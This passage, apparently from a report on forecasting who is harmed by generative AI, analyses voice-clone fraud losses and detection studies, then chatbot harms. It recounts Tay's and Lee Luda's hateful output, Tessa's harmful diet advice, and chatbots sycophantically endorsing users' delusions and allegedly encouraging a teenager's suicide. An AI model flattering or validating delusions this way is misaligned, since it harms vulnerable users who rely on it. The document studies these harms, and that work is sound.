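By comparison, victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, the category that includes fake calls from grandchildren. The FBI report gives that figure for all ages combined, so it does not show how much older people lost. It is also unclear from the wording whether the figure excludes distress calls made without AI. If every victim had lost $15,000, as Brightwell did, $5 million would represent about 330 families.

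Victims of distress calls may be especially reluctant to report them, but under-reporting would have to be extreme to close the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, estimates that older adults' true losses to fraud in 2024 may have been as high as $81.5 billion, about 34 times the $2.4 billion reported. Multiplying the $5 million by 34 gives $170 million, only about a quarter of the investment losses that victims did report.

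Companies also lost more than families did. Businesses reported $30 million in losses to AI-assisted "business email compromise", in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. These losses came from only 135 complaints, an average of about $224,000 each. Some of these frauds used cloned voices and others used only generated emails, so the losses are only roughly comparable with those from distress calls. Even so, companies, which were already victims in 2019, were still losing large sums in 2025.

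A forecaster who relied on the most memorable story would have been right about which age group had the largest losses but wrong about the method used to deceive them. The method matters for prevention because a family code word could have protected Brightwell but would not have helped Beauchamp.

### Can listeners recognise a clone?

Older people could lose more because criminals approach them more often, because they believe the caller more often, or because they have more money to lose. Listening experiments can test only whether older people are easier to deceive.

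Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs and recruited 604 listeners for two tests. In one, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. They judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for two different people who sounded alike. In the other test, listeners knew that some clips were fake and correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

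Fraud is more like the test in which listeners were not warned, since victims do not expect a fake. Longer clips helped listeners who were looking for a fake, which suggests that a fraudster does better if the cloned voice says only a few panicked words before a supposed lawyer takes over the call.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with clones based on about four minutes of speech. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They were much better at spotting synthetic voices that did not copy anyone, judging 41% of those to be human in a separate test. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less natural.

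All of these speakers were strangers to the listeners. A mother who has heard her daughter speak for thousands of hours may well notice something wrong with a clone of her voice, though crying and a bad phone line would hide many of the differences. Neither experiment measured how often people mistake a clone for someone they love, which is the number a forecaster most needs.

The evidence on age is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of listeners' age in either test, but their listeners averaged 35 years old, so the tests could have missed a decline that begins late in life. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* (Herrmann and Cui, 2025) compared adults in their twenties and thirties with those aged 53 to 79. The older group more often mistook computer speech for a human voice, and the result held in a second version of the test and in another experiment with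 161 people.

The gap between the age groups remained when Herrmann and Cui removed the sounds above 4 kHz, so the high-frequency hearing loss common in older people seems unlikely to explain it. People who were better at recognising emotions from tone of voice were also better at spotting computer speech, and this explained part of the age difference. The experiments used stock voices from Google, not clones. Since younger listeners also struggle with good clones, the age gap might shrink as fakes improve.

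In studies of fake speech more generally, people do better than chance but not by much:

| Study | What listeners heard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis cited in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) | Real and fake audio from several experiments | 62% correct, from only eight results |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Real speech and fakes from 138 systems | 71% of fakes and 64% of real clips correct |
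| Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?* | Scam scripts read by people or stock AI voices | 37.5% correct, from 22 listeners |

The last result is worse than guessing, but it is based on only two human and two artificial voices, and participants may have found those two humans robotic. The second result is more reliable because 1,768 people took part. Compared with a 2021 experiment, listeners' accuracy on fakes had barely changed, from 73% to 71%, while their accuracy on real speech had fallen from 73% to 64%. People had become more suspicious without becoming better at detecting fakes. A daughter who really was in an accident may now find it harder to convince her mother, and she would be another victim missing from fraud reports.

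People who cannot tell that a voice is fake can still check who is calling. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) draws on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an American retirement community. Many had agreed on code words with their families or said they would call a relative to check. Some pointed out that calling fails if the relative does not answer, and others doubted that a fake voice could fool them. Relatives who can be reached quickly serve as guardians in the criminologists' sense, so an older person with no close family may be in more danger than one with poor hearing. The FBI figures cannot be used to test this because they do not include whether complainants lived alone or had anyone to call.

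### Number of victims, size of loss and recovery

The Biden call reached more people than any fraud described here. The recording cost $150 and went to tens of thousands of voters, while about 22,000 people complained to the FBI about AI in 2025. But most of those voters presumably suffered little. Ranking groups by complaints gives a different result again, since people under 60 or of unknown age filed 86% of them.

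Ranking the groups by total money lost changes the order. One Hong Kong branch manager transferred $35 million, seven times what Americans reported losing to distress scams in a year. A handful of companies would rank ahead of hundreds of families, and older investors would rank ahead of both.

Neither measure shows how hard it is to recover from a loss. A younger person who loses $28,000, the average for their group in the FBI figures, and can save $5,000 a year would replace the money in under six years. A retired person who loses $112,000, the average for theirs, and has no wages may never replace it. Abigail Ruvalcaba, a 66-year-old Californian, sent more than $81,000 to a fraudster who used fake videos of a television actor. She also sold her home for far less than it was worth and gave him most of the proceeds, according to the Senate Aging Committee. A company might recover more easily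 from a loss of the same size.

Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for 74% of the AI losses, and these payments are difficult to reverse, which makes recovery harder still. Victims can also suffer psychological harm. According to the Senate Aging Committee, by the end of 2025 the FBI had warned more than 8,100 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, with or without AI, and referred 80 of them to specialists for suicide intervention.

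A forecast of expected harm should base severity on how a loss affects the victim's life rather than on the dollar amount. On that basis, older people probably belong near the top of the list of people deceived, even though they file a minority of the complaints, because their losses are larger and they have fewer working years left. This holds even if they are no easier to fool than younger people.

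Harm to the people imitated needs a separate forecast, because fraud complaints almost never include it. When a criminal copies a grandson's voice, the grandson loses no money and may never hear the call. A voice actor may lose work to a clone for years, and she cannot change her voice as she would a stolen password. Hutiri and colleagues describe Latin American voice actors left without work or income by foreign cloning companies, losses that the FBI's $893 million figure would not include.

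## Chatbots and the users they harm

In most documented cases of serious harm from a chatbot, the victim is the person using it, although the first chatbots to cause public scandals harmed other people.

### From bystanders to users

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the style of a teenager. Users found that they could make it repeat whatever they typed. Within a day it had praised Hitler and insulted Jews, Black people and feminists, and Microsoft took it offline. The South Korean company Scatter Lab had a similar failure with Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it released in December 2020 and withdrew the next month. Users shared screenshots of replies that demeaned lesbians, Black people and disabled people.

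Most of the people the two chatbots insulted had never written to either one. Routine activity theory fits Tay quite well, because trolls who already wanted to abuse these groups found a new tool and an audience.

The chatbot Tessa harmed the people it was meant to help. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered it on its website and was about to close its telephone helpline. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and lose weight, and the charity took it down. Researchers had originally given Tessa a fixed set of replies, but the company that ran it later added generative AI. Forecasting who would be harmed required no theory, because almost everyone who used Tessa was worried about an eating disorder, and ordinary diet advice can be dangerous to such people.

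Other users came to harm through chatbots they treated as companions. On Christmas Day 2021 a lonely British 19-year-old broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. According to *What to make of AI psychosis*, court records showed that a chatbot had reinforced his belief that he was an assassin. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. By 2025 journalists were also reporting delusions in people who had first used chatbots for everyday tasks. One man with no psychiatric diagnosis asked ChatGPT about his son's schoolwork and spent the next three weeks convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula.

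The victims changed partly because chatbot replies became more private. Tay posted its insults in public, where anyone could read them, but normally only the user sees ChatGPT's replies. People other than the user still get hurt in some cases. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about his paranoid beliefs.

Harm to users also took longer to appear. Abusive output began within hours for Tay and within weeks for Lee Luda, but Setzer died about 17 months after Character.AI opened to the public. A 90-day window would have captured the abusive output but not his death.

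### How a conversation goes wrong

Many of these conversations begin harmlessly, with a work task or a homework question. The user finds the chatbot helpful and moves on to grief, religion or a theory of their own, and the conversation gets very long. Harvard University's interview *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) lists as risks conversations of thousands of messages, a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and perhaps the use of voice instead of text.

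The length of a conversation matters because a language model bases each reply on the earlier messages. If those messages are full of talk about a secret mission, the model is more likely to continue that talk. Researchers tested this with a scripted user who became more deluded over 116 turns, and compared the replies at the start, after 50 turns and at the end. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini had the highest risk scores, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest. The same person could therefore face quite different risks depending on which chatbot they use.

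The second factor is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to endorse whatever the user believes. It arises because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like being agreed with. Cheng and colleagues found that popular models validated users 50% more than other people did.

Constant agreement could mislead even someone who reasons fairly normally. Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. After $n$ agreeing replies, the user's odds are

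$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^n.$$

Suppose a user thinks a belief has a 1% chance of being true, and assumes a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with it if it is true. After ten agreeing replies, the user would put the probability at about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies are not evidence, and the probability should still be 1%. Real delusions do not form by calculation, but the example shows how much a person can go wrong by treating flattery as confirmation.

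Memory makes the agreement more convincing. *Chatbot psychosis*, a psychiatry journal editorial by the psychologists Kumari and Otermans (2026), describes a chatbot that recalls personal details and refers to earlier conversations. The user may come to think it understands them and shares their beliefs. Memory can also carry the delusion into the next conversation, so starting a new chat may not help.

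The last condition is that nobody else intervenes. In the example above, suppose the user tells a friend about the idea after ten agreeing replies, and thinks the friend is ten times as likely to object if the idea is false as if it is true. One objection would bring the odds back to about even. But a chatbot is available when friends are asleep, and a user who feels understood by it may stop talking to people who express doubts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first.

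This account includes all three parts of the user rule: heavy use, earlier vulnerability and a lack of anyone to contradict the chatbot. Under the rule, these are facts about a person that a developer could record before a release. But heavy use and isolation can also grow during the conversations, so a user who looked safe on the first day might not be safe a month later.

### What psychiatric records contain

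In the largest clinical search, researchers in Denmark looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings in 10.7 million notes from one region's psychiatric services. The notes covered nearly 54,000 people who had contact with those services between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers found 181 matching notes about 126 patients. Two of them read every matching note and judged that 38 patients had possibly been harmed. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five.

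The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the team searched. This is not a rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search covered only one brand by name. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the match is a coincidence. It does not show that psychiatric patients are no more at risk than the general public, because the patient figure depends on what clinicians happened to write down, while OpenAI's depends on what software detected in conversations.

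Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study and had warned of such delusions in 2023, suspects that there are many more cases than the 38 it found. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he advises caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, while the researchers stress that they did not show a direct causal relationship. The study's entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), omits that caveat. Its machine-written explanation states that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides.

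In the Danish figures, women were 51% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot but 39% of the 38 who may have been harmed. This means that about 15 of 64 women (23%) and 23 of 62 men (37%) may have been harmed. A gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that men are at greater risk.

A second team searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for patients whose main diagnosis included psychosis and whose notes mentioned AI. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes 73 such patients. Three raters judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", a label for delusions tied to chatbot use. It is not a formal diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it.

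The raters also classified AI's role in each case. In 18 of the 28 cases, it was mainly an "amplifier" that made an existing condition worse. The other categories were a catalyst that set off the illness, a co-author that helped develop the delusion, and an object that the delusion was about. The distinction affects prevention because a doctor may already know a patient whose illness a chatbot amplifies, but is less likely to know someone whose illness it sets off.

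Seventeen of the 28 patients, or 61%, were in their first episode of psychosis, a significantly higher proportion than in the other two groups. This might mean that people are most easily influenced when a delusion is still forming. But people in a first episode tend to be young and may use chatbots more, and doctors probably ask more questions about a new illness than about a familiar one. The 17 unharmed users are the most useful comparison because they had also used AI, but they are too few to show which explanation is right.

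Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The number of ChatGPT users also rose steeply afterward, so the timing alone does not show that GPT-4o caused the harm.

### The 26-year-old with no earlier psychosis

Counts from records leave out nearly everything about how a person became ill. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one patient in detail, using her chat logs. She was a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After 36 hours without proper sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o, first for everyday tasks and then to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

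At first, ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But she kept pressing it through another sleepless night, and it listed his "digital footprints", described tools for "digital resurrection", and reassured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him.

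She had never had psychosis or mania, but she had been diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and she was taking a prescription stimulant. Stimulants and lack of sleep can each contribute to psychosis. She recovered on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after stopping the medication, restarting the stimulant, sleeping badly while travelling and returning to long conversations with ChatGPT. Because these changes came together, the relapse does little to identify the cause.

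Her case also shows a problem with measuring the time to harm from a product's release. GPT-4o had been available for some time, but she became ill within days of first using it. A forecast for users may need two windows, one starting when the product comes out and another when each person begins using it.

### Free and paid ChatGPT

Researchers can test a chatbot's replies without waiting for anyone to be harmed. On August 28 and 29, 2025, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent three versions of ChatGPT 79 messages containing signs of psychosis and 79 similar messages without such signs. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that they rated the 474 replies from 0 (completely appropriate) to 2 (completely inappropriate). Dolan (2026) explains in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* that the raters did not know which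 version had written each reply.

The 26 in that headline compares psychotic messages with ordinary ones, both sent to the free version. It does not compare the free version with the paid one. It is also a ratio of odds. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, 26 times the odds would mean that 58% of replies to psychotic messages were poor, about 12 times the rate.

| Version | Odds ratio when researchers analysed all versions together | Odds ratio when they analysed each version alone |
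|---|---|---|
| Free | 26 | 43 |
| GPT-4o (earlier paid default) | Not given | 14 |
| GPT-5 Auto (paid default at the time) | 8.5 | 9 |

These figures come from NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*, and they explain why some articles about the study give 26 and others 43. Psychotic content increased the odds of a worse reply about three times as much in the free version as in GPT-5 Auto (26 divided by 8.5), which is the comparison that matters for forecasting. GPT-5 Auto did not do detectably better than GPT-4o.

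If free versions of chatbots give worse replies than paid ones, the worst replies could go to the people least able to cope with them. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the economically disadvantaged, who are presumably less likely to pay for a subscription. However, the study measured chatbot replies and not their effects on patients. Even if both versions were equally safe, most of the users harmed would be free users, because only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users subscribe, according to Dolan.

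Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the test may underestimate the problem because it used single messages, while many reported delusions developed over very long conversations. The test also used old products. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared in March 2026.

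### How many users are in crisis

Only the companies can count distress across all their users. Besides its estimates for psychosis and suicidal intent, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would have been about 1.2 million people. These groups overlap, so adding the estimates would count some people more than once. OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates, although it has replaced its models several times and gained many more users.

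The company also warns that its software flags some conversations by mistake, which is a serious problem when the conditions it looks for are rare. Suppose 5 users in 10,000 really show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Software that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 of the others would flag about 7 in 10,000 users, or 0.07%. Three of every seven flags would be false alarms. These inputs are invented, but the total matches OpenAI's estimate.

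Many of the people correctly flagged would probably have been unwell even without ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 345 people (0.29%) live with schizophrenia, four times the proportion of users whom OpenAI flagged. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts people with a diagnosis that lasts for years and the second counts users who sent worrying messages within a week.

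OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Its outside clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the estimated improvement depends partly on who judges the replies. Even so, a base rate from 2024 may be badly out of date for a model released in 2026.

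### Why press cases cannot rank the groups

Most people know about these harms from the news. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon collected 71 articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health had reportedly worsened around the time they used a chatbot. Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 described a suicide. Fifty-one of the 71 articles were about men or boys, and 21 were about people under 18.

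These percentages are shares of articles, not people. The review's abstract refers to 61 "cases" with complete information, but there were only 36 cases in total, so a death that many newspapers covered counts many times. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, and several of them could be about the same child. The search covered everything since November 2022, but the articles date only from September 2025 to January 2026. They can describe earlier deaths, but any case that newspapers covered only before September 2025 is missing.

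Suppose that minors are a tenth of all chatbot users and that each article concerns a different person. With 21 articles about minors and 35 about adults under 65, a minor would appear to be about five times as likely to be harmed as an adult:

$$\frac{21/10}{35/90} = 5.4.$$

If newspapers were also 5.4 times as likely to report harm to a child as harm to an adult, the difference would disappear. Nobody has measured what share of users in these cases are minors or how much journalists prefer stories about children, so the count is compatible with a much higher risk for minors or with no higher risk at all. Chung and colleagues caution that their figures show patterns in reporting, not differences in risk.

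The way these stories reach journalists also biases the coverage. Of the 45 articles for which the researchers recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, and the most common evidence was chat logs or screenshots. Someone has to find those logs and hire a lawyer. A person with no close family may have nobody to do this, so the isolated users who are at greatest risk according to the user rule are probably among the least likely to appear in the news.

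The articles are also poor evidence about whether people had been mentally ill before. Thirty-eight of the 71 gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, and only four mentioned any alternative explanation for what had happened.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Distress could lead to heavy chatbot use, heavy use could lead to distress, or each could make the other worse. All three would produce the same correlation. The correlation could also appear if chatbots had no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 where this is true, 10,000 people are already in distress, and 40% of them use chatbots heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 5% of distressed people and 0.1% of the others have a crisis during the year, the crisis rate will be about 1.6% among heavy users and 0.4% among the rest of the population, a nearly fourfold difference that chatbots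 did nothing to cause.

None of the clinical studies can rule this out, because they don't show what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot. ScienceAlert gives the sceptical view that there is no evidence that AI causes psychosis outright, though it may trigger or prolong an episode in susceptible people. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* likewise describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

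Distress may explain why someone opens ChatGPT at night, but not why it tells them that resurrecting the dead is becoming possible. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis of delusional users' conversations, which found that chatbots frequently reinforced their beliefs. A reply that endorses a delusion is bad whether or not the user would have become ill anyway. It remains uncertain how many people would have stayed well, or recovered sooner, if the chatbot had replied differently.

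Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

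Because participants were randomly assigned to stop using AI or continue, earlier loneliness cannot explain the result. Participants did know which group they were in, which may have affected how they answered questions about loneliness. The evidence is also not overwhelming, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The experiment did not study delusions. It matters for the user rule because 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, not company. If even this kind of use reduces contact with other people, isolation is partly a result of chatbot use as well as a reason for it.

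Some users benefit from chatbots. The Danish researchers found 32 patients who used them in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or relieving loneliness, compared with 38 who were possibly harmed. Chung and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which mental health chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term, though the trials did not systematically look for harm. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* describes a survey in which 59% of American adults who use AI socially said it gave them support they needed. A forecast that counts only the harm to a vulnerable group could lead a developer to remove something that helps many people in that group.

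### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Teenagers who use companion chatbots are a sizable group. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though a survey cannot show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

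In the same survey, 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the remaining 7% had an AI companion, they would account for only 7 of the 33 percentage points, so at least 79% of young people with an AI companion also have such a friendship. A developer that looked for danger only among those without friends would miss most of these users. But their friends may not know about the conversations, and the user rule depends on someone being able to object.

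Surveys with other definitions give very different totals. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* covers Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. According to The Express Tribune (2025), 34% of the teenagers who used companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, though such incidents were infrequent. It also reported that 80% spent more time with real friends than with companions. Teenagers aged 13 and 14 were more likely than older ones to trust a companion's advice. This is one of the few findings that separate a narrower group from teenagers in general, although it measures trust in advice rather than harm.

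Many young people may also turn to chatbots because they find professionals harder to talk to. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four countries. Just over half found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. About 28% met the threshold for suspected generalised anxiety disorder. A company could therefore have learned from a simple survey that vulnerable users were a large part of this market.

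The best-known claims of harm come from lawsuits, and most remain allegations. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with her and several other families. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding what caused the death. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT guided him towards suicide, and OpenAI denies responsibility. His death and the messages in the chat logs are established facts, but it is for the court to decide whether he would have lived without ChatGPT.

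Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI for information about users' safety. Eight attorneys general sued the company in October, according to Tech Policy Press, though their complaints are also allegations. The same month, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk because it had failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). That finding describes how the product behaved in tests and doesn't measure how many teenagers were harmed.

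Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The bankruptcy may make the facts harder to establish, because a US bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company while the proceedings continue. It does not prove that the company's chatbots caused those deaths, since companies go bankrupt for many reasons.

### Who could have been identified beforehand

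Usage data and clinical knowledge were enough to identify several of the groups in advance. The charity that offered Tessa knew why people came to its website. Companion services could see how many hours users spent in conversation and often had their stated ages. Psychiatrists had long known that patients build new technology into their delusions, so people prone to psychosis were an obvious concern once a machine could answer them. Forecasters could have used this knowledge to decide which groups to watch, but not to estimate how many people in each would be harmed or which group would have the highest rate of harm.

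The evidence for the user rule is uneven. Many reported cases involve long conversations, and researchers have shown that some chatbots handle these badly. Earlier vulnerability is harder to assess because the Danish and Vanderbilt teams searched only psychiatric records, so they would have missed anyone who stayed out of care. The claim about having nobody to object fits the mechanism, but no researcher has compared harmed and unharmed users on this point.

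Harm is hardest to forecast in people without a known illness, and "no earlier illness" can mean several things. The 26-year-old had never been psychotic but had other diagnoses. Many people in a first episode of psychosis have symptoms before any doctor records them. The man who believed in his mathematical formula had no psychiatric diagnosis. A developer that relied on medical history would probably miss all of them, even with everyone's records.

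Such people could make up most of the victims even if their individual risk is low. Suppose 1% of users have a history of psychosis and each is 20 times as likely to be harmed as anyone else. Their share of all victims would be

$$\frac{0.01 \times 20}{0.01 \times 20 + 0.99 \times 1} = 17\%.$$

The group with by far the highest rate would then account for only a sixth of the harm, so protections limited to that group would miss the rest. Both numbers in the example are invented, but the conclusion would change only if the true proportion of people with a history were much larger or the difference in risk much greater.

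A developer therefore needs to forecast dangerous patterns of use as well as which groups are at risk. Without knowing anyone's diagnosis, it can see a conversation that runs through the night, a sudden rise in hours, or a user who starts describing the chatbot as conscious. Acting on these signs will interrupt many people who are well, such as students before an exam. But a limit on all-night sessions might have stopped the 26-year-old's conversation before she was hospitalized, and a warning aimed at people with schizophrenia would not have applied to her.

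## How earlier forecasts of who would be harmed turned out

Researchers, lawyers, psychiatrists and campaigners published predictions about generative AI well before most of the harm happened. Many correctly predicted what would go wrong, but fewer identified who would be hurt. None of the predictions discussed here included a numerical probability.

### Politicians or women

In February 2018, 26 authors from universities, campaign groups and companies published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a survey of how people might misuse AI. They considered only technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, which sets a rough deadline of early 2023. They imagined realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks, and personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts. They wrote that these scenarios were "not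 intended to be definitive forecasts".

Face-swapped pornography appeared on Reddit while Brundage and colleagues were writing. They were looking for a threat to politics, and they discussed it as an early sign that people might stop trusting video. The passage does not mention the existing victims, the women whose faces the makers had used.

Another of their predictions has proved more accurate. They expected AI to make attacks take so little effort that people who had not been worth attacking would become targets. People later began making fake nudes of classmates as well as actresses, and scammers began cloning the voices of grandchildren as well as company bosses. But they predicted only that more kinds of people would become victims, not which kinds.

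The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron were more specific in *Deep Fakes*, a law review article drafted in 2018 and published in 2019. They correctly predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would "in all likelihood" be female, reasoning that women were already the main victims of cyberstalking and non-consensual pornography. They also quoted a Reddit user who wanted to make a pornographic video of an ex-girlfriend, and described another man who had used about 380 photos of a girl from his high school. Both targets were private women, and both examples came about five years before the case in Almendralejo. The examples would have supported a forecast that former partners and classmates would be common victims, but Chesney and Citron didn't make one.

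They also thought that faked audio could make false kidnapping claims more convincing, and that blackmailers could use fakes against people with nothing to hide. Reports of both had appeared by mid-2023. Their prediction about elections was much weaker, because no election could disprove that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

### What a panel in London ranked highest

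At a University College London workshop in February 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government ranked crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The organisers published the results in 2020. Small groups rated each crime by how much harm it would do, how much the criminal would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. They placed the crimes on a grid shaped like a bell curve, with room for only one at each extreme, so the results are ranks, not probabilities.

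The panel ranked faked audio and video highest. In one of its examples, a criminal poses as someone's child on a video call to get money from elderly parents. Four years later, newspapers were reporting similar scams, though by phone rather than video. The panel had predicted the method and the victim well, but its example gave no indication of how much harm the method would do compared with others. In the FBI's figures for 2025, victims lost far more money to investment scams than to scams in which someone impersonated a relative.

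The panel did worse on sexual abuse. Its ranking had no separate entry for sexual images made without consent. The delegates placed AI-assisted stalking, which included abuse within relationships, near the bottom because they thought a crime against one person at a time could not grow much. They seem to have imagined one offender with many victims, but an image editor can also do great harm when a million users each target one person.

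The organisers' formula made this mistake more costly. They scored each crime as

$$\min(\text{achievability} + \text{difficulty of stopping},\ \text{harm} + \text{profit}).$$

On a scale from −3 to 3, a crime might score 2 for achievability, 2 for difficulty of stopping, −1 for harm and 0 for profit. Its overall score is the smaller of 4 (achievability plus difficulty of stopping) and −1 (harm plus profit), so it ranks low even though it is easy to commit and hard to stop. The expected harm formula avoids this problem because it counts the victims separately from how badly each one suffers.

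### Twenty-one risks

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* appeared in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. It lists 21 risks and describes some as already established. One of the 21 is that a model that works less well for some social groups could harm people who are already disadvantaged. For deliberate misuse, the paper's summary describes the people who might cause harm but doesn't identify particular victims.

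Toxic output, also on the list, did turn out to be common, accounting for 48 of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied. But "disadvantaged groups" covers so many people that almost any result would fit. A long list is also likely to contain at least one correct forecast by luck. If each of 21 independent risks had a 10% chance of materialising, the chance that at least one would is $1 - 0.9^{21}$, or 89%. A developer could use a list like this to decide what to test, but not to rank groups.

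### People prone to psychosis

In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a journal editorial that chatbots could be risky for a much narrower group, people prone to delusions. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he based this on a "gut feeling" after trying them himself. He gave no probability or date. Less than two years later, Østergaard (2025) gave his paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* the subtitle "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

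One of Østergaard's made-up examples in 2023 was a person who stays up all night with a chatbot, thinks they have found a way to save the planet and emails it to Al Gore. In 2025 a Danish student spent eight weeks in intense conversations with ChatGPT, came to believe he could help protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market, and contacted several politicians. His case closely resembled the example, but he had no personal or family history of mental illness, so he was not obviously in the group Østergaard had said was at risk.

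Whether this case counts for or against the forecast depends on what "prone to psychosis" means. If it means people with an earlier diagnosis or an affected relative, the forecast did not cover the student. If it means anyone who could become psychotic under enough stress, the forecast covers him, but it would also cover every other victim and so could never be wrong. A forecaster has to choose a definition that can be checked before a person becomes ill.

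The early evidence Østergaard received was also biased toward reports of harm. After the editorial, chatbot users and their relatives sent him accounts that supported his concern, while people who had used a chatbot without trouble had little reason to write. Aarhus University quotes him as quite certain that chatbots contribute to delusions, but he calls his own opinion "quite uninteresting" and wants case reports, patient interviews and experiments to test it. Later clinical searches found possible cases but did not establish their cause.

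### The letter about Grok

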